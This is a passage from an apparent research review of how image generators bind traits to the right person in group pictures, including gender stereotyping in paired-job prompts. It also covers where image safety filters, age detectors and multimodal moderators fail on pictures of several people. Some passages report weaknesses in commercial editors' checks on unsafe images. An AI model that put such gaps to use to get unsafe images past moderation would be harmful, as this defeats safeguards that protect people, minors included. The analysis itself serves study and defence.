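This result is less impressive than it looks because the comparisons were lopsided. Within each match-up, every pair of pictures came from the same two generators. Where the judges agreed, they preferred the same generator in 90.5% of pairs in one match-up and 98.3% in the other. A measure can therefore score high by consistently favouring the generator that is usually better, without detecting errors in particular pictures. Face recognition also ignores everything below the chin, so ArcFace will give a picture full marks even if two men have swapped jackets, as long as each has his own face.

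Asking a general AI model to judge isn't yet a good substitute, at least for models released in 2025. Tian and colleagues took pairs of comparisons, one in which people saw confusion between two faces and one in which they didn't, and checked how often each score ranked the confused one higher. Their face measure did so 85% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69% and GPT-5.2 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. For confused poses, GPT-5.2 was right only 48% of the time. Gemini did better than their measure on one task, deciding whether a person had kept the right expression.

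### Generators released since these tests

The strongest generators in these benchmarks date from 2025. None of the four benchmarks includes GPT-Image-2 or a later OpenAI model, and their newest Google model is Nano Banana Pro. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, according to PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos*, and has since introduced Images 2.6.

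PhotoWorkout describes the main improvement in version 2.5 as better editing, with faces, backgrounds and layouts that stay stable over repeated changes. MultiBind measures a different ability, which is keeping several faces distinct within one picture.

A newer benchmark by Ren and colleagues, from September 2026, includes pictures with several subjects, and some of its human judges knew the people in them. A judge who knows someone can notice a wrong face that a stranger would accept. The results favour the approach that the researchers' own company sells, most clearly when the new picture differs a lot from the references or the references show little of the person. The scores measure how well a system preserves each identity, so a lower score could mean that a face took on someone else's features or that it changed in some other way.

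On GenOlympiad's difficult general requests, GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement more than twice as often as GPT-Image-1.5. It would probably also score higher than the older model's 28.1% on MIBE, but GenOlympiad has too few tasks about people to estimate by how much.

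## What is known about gender, age and body features in particular

Whether a generator gives a stated trait to the right person is a separate question from what it chooses when no trait is stated. If a user asks for a surgeon and a nurse, and the generator draws a male surgeon and a female nurse, it has made no binding error, because the request left gender open. If the user had asked for a female surgeon and a male nurse, the same picture would be a binding error, because the genders are swapped.

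Most research on gender looks at which gender a generator draws when the prompt doesn't specify one. This doesn't establish how reliably the generator follows explicit requests, since one that makes 95% of unspecified surgeons male may still draw a woman whenever a user asks for one. Strong defaults do make errors more likely, because an explicit request has to outweigh them.

### When the request states a gender

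OpenAI writes in its March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o that it expects the model to follow any attributes a user specifies, but its bias tests exclude such requests. The closest test covers attributes that a request only implies, as in a picture of the founding fathers. The people pictured had the expected attributes 97% of the time with GPT-4o and 92% with DALL·E 3.

Generators can draw the requested gender and still portray men and women differently. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which every generator drew the requested gender, but the man did the job while the woman posed for the camera. A test that checked only gender would pass all of these pictures.

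Earlier evidence on whether generators follow such instructions is less favourable. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, in which explicitly asking for people who break a stereotype had limited effect. None of these works reports how often a generator gives the gender stated for one of two people to the other.

### The Paired Stereotype Test

The most detailed evidence on defaults in pictures of two people is now more than two years old. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) tested DALL·E 3 with requests that named two jobs but no genders. They chose 20 stereotypically male jobs, such as carpenter, lawyer and CEO, and 20 stereotypically female ones, such as librarian, nurse and secretary. Each request placed one job from each list side by side, and the 400 possible pairs, each in both left-right orders, gave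 800 requests. For comparison, they also requested each job alone three times, for 120 pictures. They had planned to include Stable Diffusion 2, but it usually failed to draw two people.

Three crowd workers labelled each person's appearance as masculine or feminine, and their labels agreed closely (kappa was about 0.9). Wan and Chang then calculated a stereotype score, which on a scale of 100 is

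score = 100 × (people who match the stereotype − people who don't) / all people

A score of 100 means that everyone matches the stereotype, 0 means that half do, and −100 means that everyone reverses it.

A second test compared senior and junior roles in the same line of work, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The stereotype is a man in the senior role and a woman in the junior one. To limit costs, the researchers made only 216 pictures of pairs.

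| Job or role | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a male stereotype | −30.0 | 49.7 |
| Jobs with a female stereotype | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| All jobs | 10.0 | 47.4 |
| Senior roles | −27.8 | 20.4 |
| Junior roles | 37.0 | 17.6 |
| All roles | 4.6 | 19.0 |

The score for all jobs means that 55% of the people DALL·E 3 drew alone matched the stereotype, compared with 74% of those it drew in pairs. Pictures of pairs therefore had 1.47 matching people on average, so both people matched in at least 47% of them. If DALL·E 3 had picked each person's gender at random, with equal odds, both would have matched in 25%.

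The whole increase came from the jobs with a male stereotype. DALL·E 3 drew men in 35% of these jobs when the person was alone and in 75% when there was a second person. In the jobs with a female stereotype, the share of women fell only slightly, from 75% to 72.5%.

The 37-point rise for jobs is about twice its margin of error, by a rough calculation that treats the pictures as independent. The 14-point rise for roles is smaller than its margin of at least 16 points, so it could be chance, but the 48-point rise for senior roles alone is too large to dismiss as chance. Results for single occupations are much less reliable, since three solo pictures per job allow only four possible scores.

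### What the second person changed

Wan and Chang conclude that contrasting roles reveal a bias that isn't visible in single portraits. That is plausible, but their comparison both adds a second person and gives that person a job with the opposite stereotype. Pairing two jobs with the same stereotype, such as CEO and lawyer, would have separated the two effects, but none of the tested pairs did this.

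Another possibility is that DALL·E 3 tended to draw one man and one woman whenever a picture had two people, then assigned their jobs according to the stereotype. The scores fit this explanation, since across all jobs, men made up 30% of the people drawn alone and 51% of the people drawn in pairs.

The solo pictures are also an odd baseline. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) also found that DALL·E 3 favoured women, while two versions of Stable Diffusion favoured men. They noticed that OpenAI's system changed their prompts before generating the pictures, and suggest that this may explain the difference.

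In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), four versions of Stable Diffusion and GPT-Image-1 drew only men when asked for a single construction worker. In Wan and Chang's test, DALL·E 3 drew three construction workers alone and all three were women, but 85% of those it drew in pairs were men. Three pictures are too few to prove much, but hidden instructions to vary people's gender would produce this result if they worked better for one person than for two. The Paired Stereotype Test would then be measuring a weakness in OpenAI's correction as well as a bias in the model, though users got stereotyped pairs either way.

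Wan and Chang also tried to correct the bias. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either job, regardless of gender, lowered the score from 92 to 26 for the most stereotyped jobs. For senior and junior roles, it moved the score from 19.0 to −11.1, a slight reversal of the stereotype. They then had GPT-4 check several pictures for bias and, if it found any, write extra guidelines for the generator. This brought the scores to 2.0 for jobs and 5.1 for roles. DALL·E 3 could therefore draw the less familiar combinations, but seldom did so without such instructions.

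No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on a newer generator, but later studies cover parts of the question. *Newer Is Not Fairer* includes a comparison with GPT-Image-1, using 20 of its pictures for each of five occupations. Men made up 80% of GPT-Image-1's programmers and 35% of its nurses, while at least 97% of the open models' programmers were men. With 20 pictures per occupation, most of the GPT-Image-1 percentages could be off by about 20 points.

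*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) tested pictures with about three faces in each. Ordinary requests written by a language model produced 61% male faces. Searching for wording that brought out a bias could raise this share to 78% or lower it to 51%. The share of men therefore depends a good deal on phrasing, but these figures don't show which person got which role.

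### How a balanced group can have stereotyped roles

OpenAI's figures show less gender bias in pictures of groups than in pictures of individuals, which seems at first to contradict Wan and Chang. The company used prompts that didn't specify people's traits, such as "a doctor" or a request for three construction workers, and labelled the resulting images automatically.

| Share of people | DALL·E 3, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, individuals | GPT-4o, groups |
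|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 61% | 79% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 81% | 67% | 64% |
| Light-skinned | 90% | 88% | 59% | 62% |

Both results can hold, because the share of men in a group doesn't depend on what each man is doing. Take four pictures of a CEO and an assistant:

| Picture | CEO | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Woman |
| 2 | Man | Woman |
| 3 | Man | Woman |
| 4 | Woman | Man |

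There are four men and four women, so the group is balanced. But six of the eight people match the stereotype and two don't, which gives a stereotype score of 100 × (6 − 2) / 8 = 50. If picture 3 had a female CEO and a male assistant instead, the score would be 0 and the group would still be balanced.

DALL·E 3's pairs in the Paired Stereotype Test looked much like these four pictures. Just over half of the people were men, and the score was 47. OpenAI's figures don't include such a score, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4o does better. A request for three construction workers couldn't reveal the problem, because all three have the same job.

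OpenAI reports that 86% of the people in DALL·E 3's single-person pictures were male, while the figure in Wan and Chang's test works out to 30%. OpenAI used different requests, including ones like "a happy person", and reached DALL·E 3 through a chat model. Neither source explains the gap, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the solo baseline.

OpenAI also reports Shannon entropy, a measure of variety that is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. GPT-4o scored 0.27 for individuals and 0.95 for groups. A 79:21 split on every request for an individual would give 0.74, well above the actual score, so most of these requests probably produced nearly all men or nearly all women. A 56:44 split on every group request would give 0.99, close to the actual score, so most group requests must have produced a fairly even mix.

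A third measure is harder to compare between individuals and groups because pictures of groups contain more people, which makes an exception more likely. OpenAI made 20 pictures per request and checked whether at least one person across the 20 pictures differed in gender from the rest. This was true for 46% of requests for individuals and 100% of requests for groups. If each person had a 5% chance of being a woman, 20 portraits would include at least one woman 64% of the time, and 20 pictures of three people would do so 95% of the time.

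Race and skin tone didn't even out in groups the way gender did. With GPT-4o, the share of men was 23 percentage points lower in pictures of groups than in pictures of individuals, but the share of white people was only 3 points lower and the share of light-skinned people was 3 points higher. A tendency to mix men and women would explain this better than a general increase in variety, though OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

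### What a large audit leaves out

Larger studies of gender don't necessarily provide more evidence about groups. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 3,217 requests about everyday activities, places, objects and jobs, each describing one person without stating a gender. Five open generators, all versions of Flux or Stable Diffusion 3, each made 200 pictures per request, or 3,217,000 in total.

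The models drew men by default and women mostly in stereotypically female settings. Women appeared in about 88% of pictures about baby care, 3% of those about mowing and 1% of those about construction jobs. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) found a similar lean toward men in a smaller test of three open generators. Of 300 pairings of a request with a generator, 74.7% leaned male and 31.7% produced only men.

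Girrbach and colleagues kept 2,293,295 pictures for their analysis. They removed any picture that showed no people, nobody whose gender was clear, or at least one man and one woman, but groups of a single gender could stay. They also dropped a request for a given generator if fewer than 100 of its 200 pictures remained.

Girrbach and colleagues had good reason to remove mixed-gender pictures, since they wanted to assign each picture one gender. But this excludes pictures that show how a generator divides work between men and women, such as one of a man mowing the lawn while a woman holds the baby. They don't report how many mixed-gender pictures they removed. They removed 923,705 pictures in total, and 302,829 of those showed nobody of clear gender, so mixed-gender pictures were at most 19% of everything generated.

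The filter can also exaggerate the imbalance. Suppose a request produces 60 pictures of a man, 40 of a woman and 100 of a man and a woman together. The audit would count only the 100 pictures that show one person and report 40% women. Counting everyone gives 140 women out of 300 people, or 47%.

The audit also doesn't cover requests that state a gender, such as one for a female engineer, so its results apply only to requests that leave gender unstated. Girrbach and colleagues mention this as a limitation.

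### Age and build

There is much less evidence on age, and most of it comes from research with another purpose. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) wanted better training data for software that describes pedestrians in security footage, so they used Stable Diffusion 3 to make pictures of single pedestrians in places such as airports and shopping centres. One attribute they requested was being under 16.

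The researchers discarded pictures that lacked the requested attribute or had serious errors. In the rest, they noticed some children with a child's face but the body proportions of an adult, or something in between. They relate this to generators' general trouble with anatomy. They observed this by eye and gave no rate. Each picture had only one pedestrian, so the children's proportions can't have leaked from an adult in the same picture.

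Here too, the images showed mostly one gender when the request didn't mention any. More than 95% of the children were boys, so the researchers made a second set that asked for girls.

Adding the synthetic pictures to the training data helped the software recognise under-16s in two collections of real footage, but not in a third, where the training and test pictures showed different people. In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Pedestrian Attribute Recognition with Synthetic Data Generation* (Ayuso-Albizu, SanMiguel and Carballeira, 2025), synthetic pictures made with an older version of Stable Diffusion matched or improved recognition of every attribute except black hair and being under 16. The generated children may have been unrealistic, or small, blurry test pictures may have made age hard to recognise. The two studies share several authors, so they aren't fully independent.

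None of the studies described so far reports how often a stated age, build, disability or skin tone is given to the wrong person in pictures of two or more people. OpenAI's bias tables cover only the race and skin tone the model produces by default, and don't cover age or build. MultiBind and MIBE score faces and clothing against reference images, so an error in apparent age or build may lower a score without being identified as an age or build error.

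The identity results still give some reason to expect errors with age. Even the best generators in MultiBind sometimes blended faces, and many signs of age are in the face. If an elderly woman's face takes on some of a young man's features, she may well look younger. MultiBind didn't measure apparent age, so this is a guess. For build, it is unclear which way the evidence points, because clothes hide much of a person's shape and the benchmarks that score clothing don't score the body underneath separately.

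### Errors in the labels

Measuring any of these traits requires labeling each person, and software that works well on pictures of one person can fail on pictures of two. Wan and Chang compared human labels with those from BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. With one person in the picture, agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.90. With two people, they asked BLIP about the person on the left or right, and agreement fell to 0.06, barely better than chance. FairFace, which finds each face and classifies it separately, scored 0.83 for one person and 0.89 for two.

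Random label errors make a generator look fairer than it is. If a labeller gets each person's gender wrong with probability e, regardless of the person's job, then on average

measured score = true score × (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.05, a true score of 47 would come out as about 42. With e = 0.47, it would come out as about 3, so an audit would report almost no bias.

But labelling errors aren't always random. The question to BLIP included the person's job, for example by asking about the nurse on the left. A model that associates nurses with women might answer "female" regardless of the picture, which would raise the stereotype score instead. Girrbach and colleagues reduced this risk by cutting out each person before asking a model about gender. The model was right about 228 of the 229 real photographs of single people they tested it on, but this doesn't show how well it does on generated people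 cut out of a crowded scene, where part of someone else may still be visible.

Age and build are harder to label than gender. Alonso and colleagues tested their recognition software on one collection of real security footage, before they added synthetic pictures. Its F1 score was 95.7 for women, 76.4 for people aged 31 to 45, and 69.1 for those aged 17 to 30. A high F1 score means the software finds most true cases and is usually right when it reports one. The software found only 67% of the people labelled thin, even in the pictures it had trained on. The researchers also found clear mistakes in the human labels.

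Errors of this size would seriously distort a test of binding. Suppose a generator always gives two people the right ages, and a labeller judges each person's age correctly 80% of the time. If the labeller's errors are independent, it will get both ages right in only 64% of pictures, so the generator will seem to fail in the other 36%.

Even with better software, a gender label for a generated person can only describe appearance, because the person has no gender identity. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that only six considered more than two genders. They also cite a warning that existing classifiers fail to represent transgender people. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" as an option, their labelling model chose it for 332 of about 5.7 million people. The low count may reflect what the generators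 produced, a bias in the labelling model against that answer, or both.

Perceived categories are still useful for checking whether a picture matches a request, because a user who asks for an elderly woman wants a figure who looks like one. But people differ in how they judge age and build, so a test of either would need several human judges per picture and would have to report how often they disagreed.

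## How safety filters judge a picture with several people

A safety filter that checks finished pictures also has a binding problem. Some platforms prohibit pictures of minors drinking alcohol. Suppose a picture shows a twelve-year-old girl and her father at a restaurant table, with a glass of juice and a glass of wine. The picture is fine if the father is drinking the wine, but it breaks the rule if the girl is. Both versions contain the same people and drinks, so the filter has to connect each drink with the right person.

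Three safety filter designs are common. A whole-picture classifier gives the picture a single score. A face-by-face filter judges every face it finds and flags the picture if any face meets its criterion. A multimodal model, which takes both text and pictures, can compare the whole scene with a written policy. None of the filter tests described here gives separate error rates for pictures of one, two or eight people, so we can only infer the effect of group size from how each design works and from tests of related tasks.

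### One score for the whole picture

Many older filters use CLIP to convert a picture into a single list of numbers, then turn that list into a score. Four of the five conventional filters that Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested in *UnsafeBench* are built on CLIP. One of these, supplied with Stable Diffusion, compares the picture with a set of sensitive concepts. Another, Q16, compares it with two learned descriptions, one for acceptable pictures and one for unacceptable ones.

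One list of numbers has to describe everyone in the picture. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP's lists for photographs with its lists for the names of the objects in them. The more objects a photograph contained, the less its list resembled the list for any one of their names. Beyond six to eight objects, the photographs matched the names only about as well as pictures of random noise did. Each person therefore probably affects the list less as more people are added, but the result doesn't mean that filters fail with eight people, because a filter trained for one kind of content can pick up weaker signals than this simple comparison can.

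The position and prominence of things in a picture also affect how well CLIP-type encoders recognise them. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of these encoders on photographs of two objects. All 17 were worse at recognising what was in the picture when one object was away from the centre. A large version of OpenAI's CLIP chose the right description for 94.2% of pictures when that object was in the centre and 76.7% when it wasn't. Encoders also did worse with off-centre objects in artificial pictures that kept the objects the same size. In a few examples from *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP barely registered a person when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated the picture. Someone small in the background of a group photograph may get little weight for the same reasons, though these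 tests didn't use groups of people.

Much of the loss happens when the network condenses its separate lists for each patch of the picture into one summary list. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much these lists reveal about which features belong to the same object. The patch lists together contained nearly all of that information, but the summary contained less than half. Chew and colleagues also found that objects missing from the summary were still present in the patch lists. They recovered some of these objects without retraining the encoder by making the summary draw more on the patch lists.

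Condensing the picture also makes it harder to tell who has what. Kang and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of CLIP, in which a picture's list is essentially the sum of the lists for its contents. The two restaurant pictures would then have the same list, because the order of a sum doesn't matter:

(girl + juice) + (father + wine) = (girl + wine) + (father + juice)

No filter could separate these pictures using that list alone. The lists that CLIP actually produces keep a little more information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each object's attributes from CLIP's lists. Accuracy was about 90% for scenes with two objects and about 60% for scenes with many, still well above chance. The scenes were computer-generated and showed simple shapes instead of people.

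### A verdict for each face

Most software for detecting minors in pictures estimates an age for each face it finds and flags the picture if any estimate is under 18. Filters for objects can likewise flag a picture because of a single object. *SafeVision* (2025), for example, counted a picture as unsafe if a weapon detector found any weapon in it.

This design doesn't average the girl with her father. Her face gets its own verdict, and a small face counts as much as a large one as long as the software finds it. But a face that the software doesn't find gets no verdict at all, and every face it does find is another chance of a false alarm. If the software wrongly flags a harmless face with probability f, and errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless picture of n people with probability

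1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the software wrongly flags a single face 2% of the time (f = 2%), the chance that it wrongly flags a picture is about 8% with four faces and 15% with eight. It therefore wrongly flags a school staff photograph of eight adults more than seven times as often as a portrait of one of them, even though it judges each face just as accurately.

Independence is a strong assumption, because dim light or an unusual camera angle can affect every face in a picture, so errors tend to occur together. The rate would stay at 2% for any number of people if errors always occurred together, and would be 16% for eight faces if they never did, slightly above the independent case. The 2% may not hold in a group, though, because faces there are usually smaller and harder to judge than in a portrait.

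A developer who sets the filter's threshold on single portraits will therefore get a different false alarm rate on groups. Requiring a higher score before flagging a face reduces false alarms, but it also lowers recall, the share of true cases that the filter catches. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented scores. The scores average 0 for harmless faces and 3 for faces that the filter should flag, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

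| Faces in the picture | False alarms per picture at 2% per face | Rate per face needed to keep 2% per picture | Share of true faces caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 83% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 0.25% | 58% |

Keeping false alarms at 2% for groups of eight would require a stricter threshold, which would miss 42% of true faces instead of 17%. If the developer applied that threshold to every picture, the filter would also miss more true faces in portraits, where the extra strictness isn't needed. A threshold that depends on the number of faces would avoid this, but true faces in groups would still be harder to catch.

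The "any" rule can also make a filter look better on groups than it is. Suppose an age filter recognises 80% of children's faces when each child is alone, but only 60% in groups of three children. It needs to recognise only one of the three to flag the picture, so it flags 94% of these groups (1 − 0.4³). Recall per picture rises from 80% to 94%, although the filter is worse at recognising each child. False alarms can also inflate recall, because a picture counts as correctly flagged even if the filter misses a girl and mistakes her father for a minor.

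A list of ages also leaves out who is drinking what. A system that combined the age filter with an alcohol detector, and flagged pictures containing both a minor and wine, would flag both restaurant pictures, including the one where the girl has juice. To tell them apart, it would need to link the glass to the person.

Some software estimates age from the body as well as the face. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes MiVOLO, which uses a crop of each. The body crop preserves some information about age when the face is small, turned away or hidden. In a tight group, though, a crop of one person's body can include part of someone else's, which could bring binding errors back. The same paper warns that age estimates are least accurate for adolescents, the group closest to most legal age limits. That problem affects portraits as well as groups, and cropping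 doesn't solve it.

### Models that reason about the scene

A multimodal model can in principle tell whether the girl in the restaurant picture is the one drinking the wine. It can normally use the separate patches of the picture, so it doesn't have to rely on a single summary. It can also follow a written policy, which makes it more flexible than a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories.

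But a model that has the information may still use it incorrectly. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model's descriptions of a scene became steadily less accurate as more objects shared features. They also discuss a test in which models asked to describe one cell of a grid added elements from neighbouring cells. Cutting the grid into separate pictures made this error much less common.

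*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The model had to find a target, such as a green T among green Ls and red Ts, and its attention went mainly to shapes that shared a feature with the target. People in a group share many more features than coloured letters do, so a model could plausibly attribute one person's age, clothing or drink to another. Larger models may do better, and finding a letter is very different from judging a picture of a family at dinner.

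Research on recognising actions comes closer, because it tests whether software can link people to objects in ordinary photographs. *A Study of Failure Modes in Two-Stage Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) compared a number of such systems, and all of them did worse on pictures of several people than on pictures of one. These systems have to solve the same problem as a safety filter that enforces a rule about drinking, though they aren't safety filters themselves.

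The study also shows how a benchmark can hide the difference. More than 60% of the pictures in the standard test set contain only one person. If the share were exactly 60%, a system that judged 95% of those pictures correctly and 80% of the rest would score 89% overall, even though its error rate would be four times as high on groups.

Safety models often return too little information to check whether they linked each detail to the right person. According to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), LlavaGuard returns "safe" or "unsafe", and ShieldGemma 2 returns a rating from 0 to 1. If either model flags the picture of the girl with wine, the output alone doesn't show whether it linked the wine to her or only detected a child and alcohol in the same picture. Testing the model on both restaurant pictures would help, because a model that ignores who has the wine should flag both or neither.

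### The Children in the Wild dataset

The best public data for studying the effect of group size comes from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an object detector to remove pictures without people from a larger web collection, then took 10,000 of the remaining captioned pictures at random. Two of the researchers labelled each picture according to whether anyone in it looked under 18. Unlike most earlier collections, this one includes drawings, statues and people whose faces aren't visible. It has 1,675 pictures with a child, 8,262 without one, and 63 on which the two researchers couldn't agree.

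Kireev and colleagues tested Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that finds faces and gives an age range for each. They tried two versions of the "any" rule. One flags a picture if the lower end of any face's range is under 18, and the other flags it if the midpoint is. A face with a range of 16 to 24 counts as a child's under the first version but not under the second, because its midpoint is 20. They also used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge from the caption alone whether the picture showed a child.

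Later that year, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 methods on the same pictures for *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They wanted to know how completely developers could remove pictures of children from training data. The table combines results from both papers. The false positive rate is the share of pictures without a child that a method wrongly flagged.

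| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Any face with a midpoint under 18 | 61.0% | 2.5% |
| Any face with a lower end under 18 | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Any face with a lower end under 18, or the caption | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| Multimodal model LLaVA-7B, picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| LLaVA-7B with the caption, or a keyword in the caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

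The best result in the first paper, 75.3%, is therefore out of date. LLaVA found far more of the children from the picture alone, with only slightly more false alarms. For the method with the highest recall in the table, nearly two thirds of the flagged pictures didn't contain a child. LLaVA had been trained on some of these pictures, but leaving them out changed recall by at most two or three percentage points.

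Hidden faces explain part of the gap between Amazon's service and LLaVA. Amazon's software found no face at all in 15.5% of the pictures with a child. In others it missed the child's face or got the age wrong. The service reached 86.1% recall, with a false positive rate of 7.1%, on a second set of about 2,000 pictures from a collection in which every picture has a detectable face. This contrast suggests that finding the face is a large part of the problem, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

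Kireev and colleagues also tried raising the age limit, so that the filter counted people who looked somewhat older than 18 as children. This increases both recall and the false positive rate. Raising recall from 64.1% to 74.9% would multiply the false positive rate by 5.5, to about 28%. At the most extreme setting, recall was 84.5% and the false positive rate was 72.1%.

The recall figures for higher age limits are especially hard to interpret for pictures of groups. If the software misses the girl's face but finds her father's, it will still flag the picture when the age limit is above his estimated age. The test counts this as a correct detection because the picture does contain a child, even though the software never found her.

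The dataset lists the number of people in each picture, but Kireev and colleagues don't split their results by it, and neither does Creţu and colleagues' comparison of the best methods. The overall false positive rate of 5.1% could therefore come from filters with very different error rates per face. If every harmless picture had one face, the rate per face would be 5.1%, and the "any" rule would wrongly flag about 34% of pictures of eight adults. If every harmless picture had three faces, the rate per face would be about 1.7%, and the figure for eight adults would be about 13%. Both calculations assume that errors on different faces are independent.

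The data should be large enough to reveal a substantial difference. If a tenth of the pictures with a child showed five or more people, there would be about 168 of them, enough to estimate recall to within about seven percentage points. A fair comparison would also have to account for the number of children in each picture, because the "any" rule has more chances to detect a child in a picture of a school class than in one of a family with an only child.

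People can overlook someone in a group too. Kireev and colleagues report that they disagreed on some early labels because one of them hadn't noticed a child in the background. They corrected these labels after discussing them, and their agreement was very high (kappa about 0.98). But if both had overlooked the same child, the label would still be wrong, and a filter that found the child would be marked as giving a false positive. Such errors are probably more common in crowded pictures.

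LLaVA's good result doesn't settle the binding question either. The researchers asked whether a picture contained a child, which a model can answer without linking the child to anything else. Both restaurant pictures have the same correct answer to that question, so a model could score perfectly on this dataset and still be unable to tell which picture breaks the rule about alcohol.

### Tests of broader safety filters

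Researchers have run larger tests of filters that cover violence, hate and other categories, but these tests don't isolate the effect of group size. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues labelled about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories. They tested the five conventional filters and three multimodal models, of which GPT-4V did best. Average F1 scores were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

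Conventional filters trained only on real photographs did worse on AI-generated pictures. Qu and colleagues link this partly to artistic styles and to layouts that combine several images in a grid. A grid is a little like a group photograph, since one score has to cover several separate subjects, but the two differ in too many other ways to treat a grid as a substitute.

The labels in *UnsafeBench* are also unsuitable for checking binding. Annotators labeled whole pictures and, if a picture broke several rules, chose the most prominent violation. A filter could therefore get full marks on a group picture without identifying the person who made it unsafe. The annotators also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47.

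The choice of filter still matters a lot. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human verdicts on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with people on 59.0% of them, a classifier from a project called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. These figures are averages over all the pictures, so they could hide a weakness on pictures of several people, even in the best filter.

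In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how complete commercial image editors respond to unsafe pictures and unsafe instructions. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness. Others asked the editor to obscure harmful content or to make the picture more harmful. They gave all 5,940 pairs to Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor.

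Google's system refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. They also refused 10.6% and 6.8% of neutral edits to safe pictures, so the unsafe content itself raised refusals by only about 14 to 16 percentage points. When the instruction was harmful, they refused almost equally often for safe and unsafe pictures.

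Sexual content was the main exception. Across all the instructions, OpenAI's system allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hateful content the figures were 65.9% and 68.1%, so it was no stricter with the unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues think the difference is because developers have worked on detecting sexual images for much longer. Commercial systems can therefore respond to what is in a picture, at least where detection methods are mature.

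Not every edit that a system allowed was a mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about whether an editor should brighten a violent photograph. They recorded only whether the system returned a picture, not whether the result was harmful. They also chose pictures with very low or very high risk scores, so the results don't cover borderline cases. Both systems use models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

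Even so, the gap between checking words and checking pictures matters for groups, because a misbinding error appears only in the picture, and these systems were much less likely to refuse based on the picture than on the words. Yang and colleagues didn't test such errors or report results by the number of people.

Misbinding can make a picture unsafe even when its request passed a text check, as Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models*. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) reports that filters also do poorly on harms that arise only from a combination, with four commercial services catching between 10% and 30% of such cases. Neither study isolates the effect of the number of people, so neither can establish whether filters work less well on a group than on a portrait.

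## What developers' published safety tests cover

If developers tested their safety filters mostly on pictures of one person, they could easily have missed a weakness on groups. OpenAI publishes test results for its image generators in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. These results don't report how many people each picture shows, so they can't settle whether OpenAI missed a weakness this way.

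In a March 2025 system card, OpenAI (2025) described a classifier for GPT-4o's image generation that distinguishes adults from children and is meant to return "child" when a picture shows both. Its recall for children was 0.97 on a test set of nearly 4,000 images, but OpenAI gives no separate result for pictures that show an adult and a child together.

The classifier could reach that figure and still do much worse on pictures that show both children and adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the pictures with children also show an adult, and that the classifier recognises 98% of the pictures without adults but 88% of the mixed ones. Its overall recall would still be 97% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 88%), although it would miss 12% of the mixed pictures and 2% of the others.

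Later documents cover more kinds of content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for each layer of filtering, and the card for Images 2.5 gives results for each policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that other companies can build into their products. It can check pictures for six of its 13 categories. Those six cover sexual content, violence and self-harm, but all the published scores are for text.

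| System and date of document | What OpenAI tested | Sample | Results by number of people | Result for adults and children together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o person classifier, March 2025 | Recognising children and adults | Close to 4,000 images | None | None, though the card states a rule |
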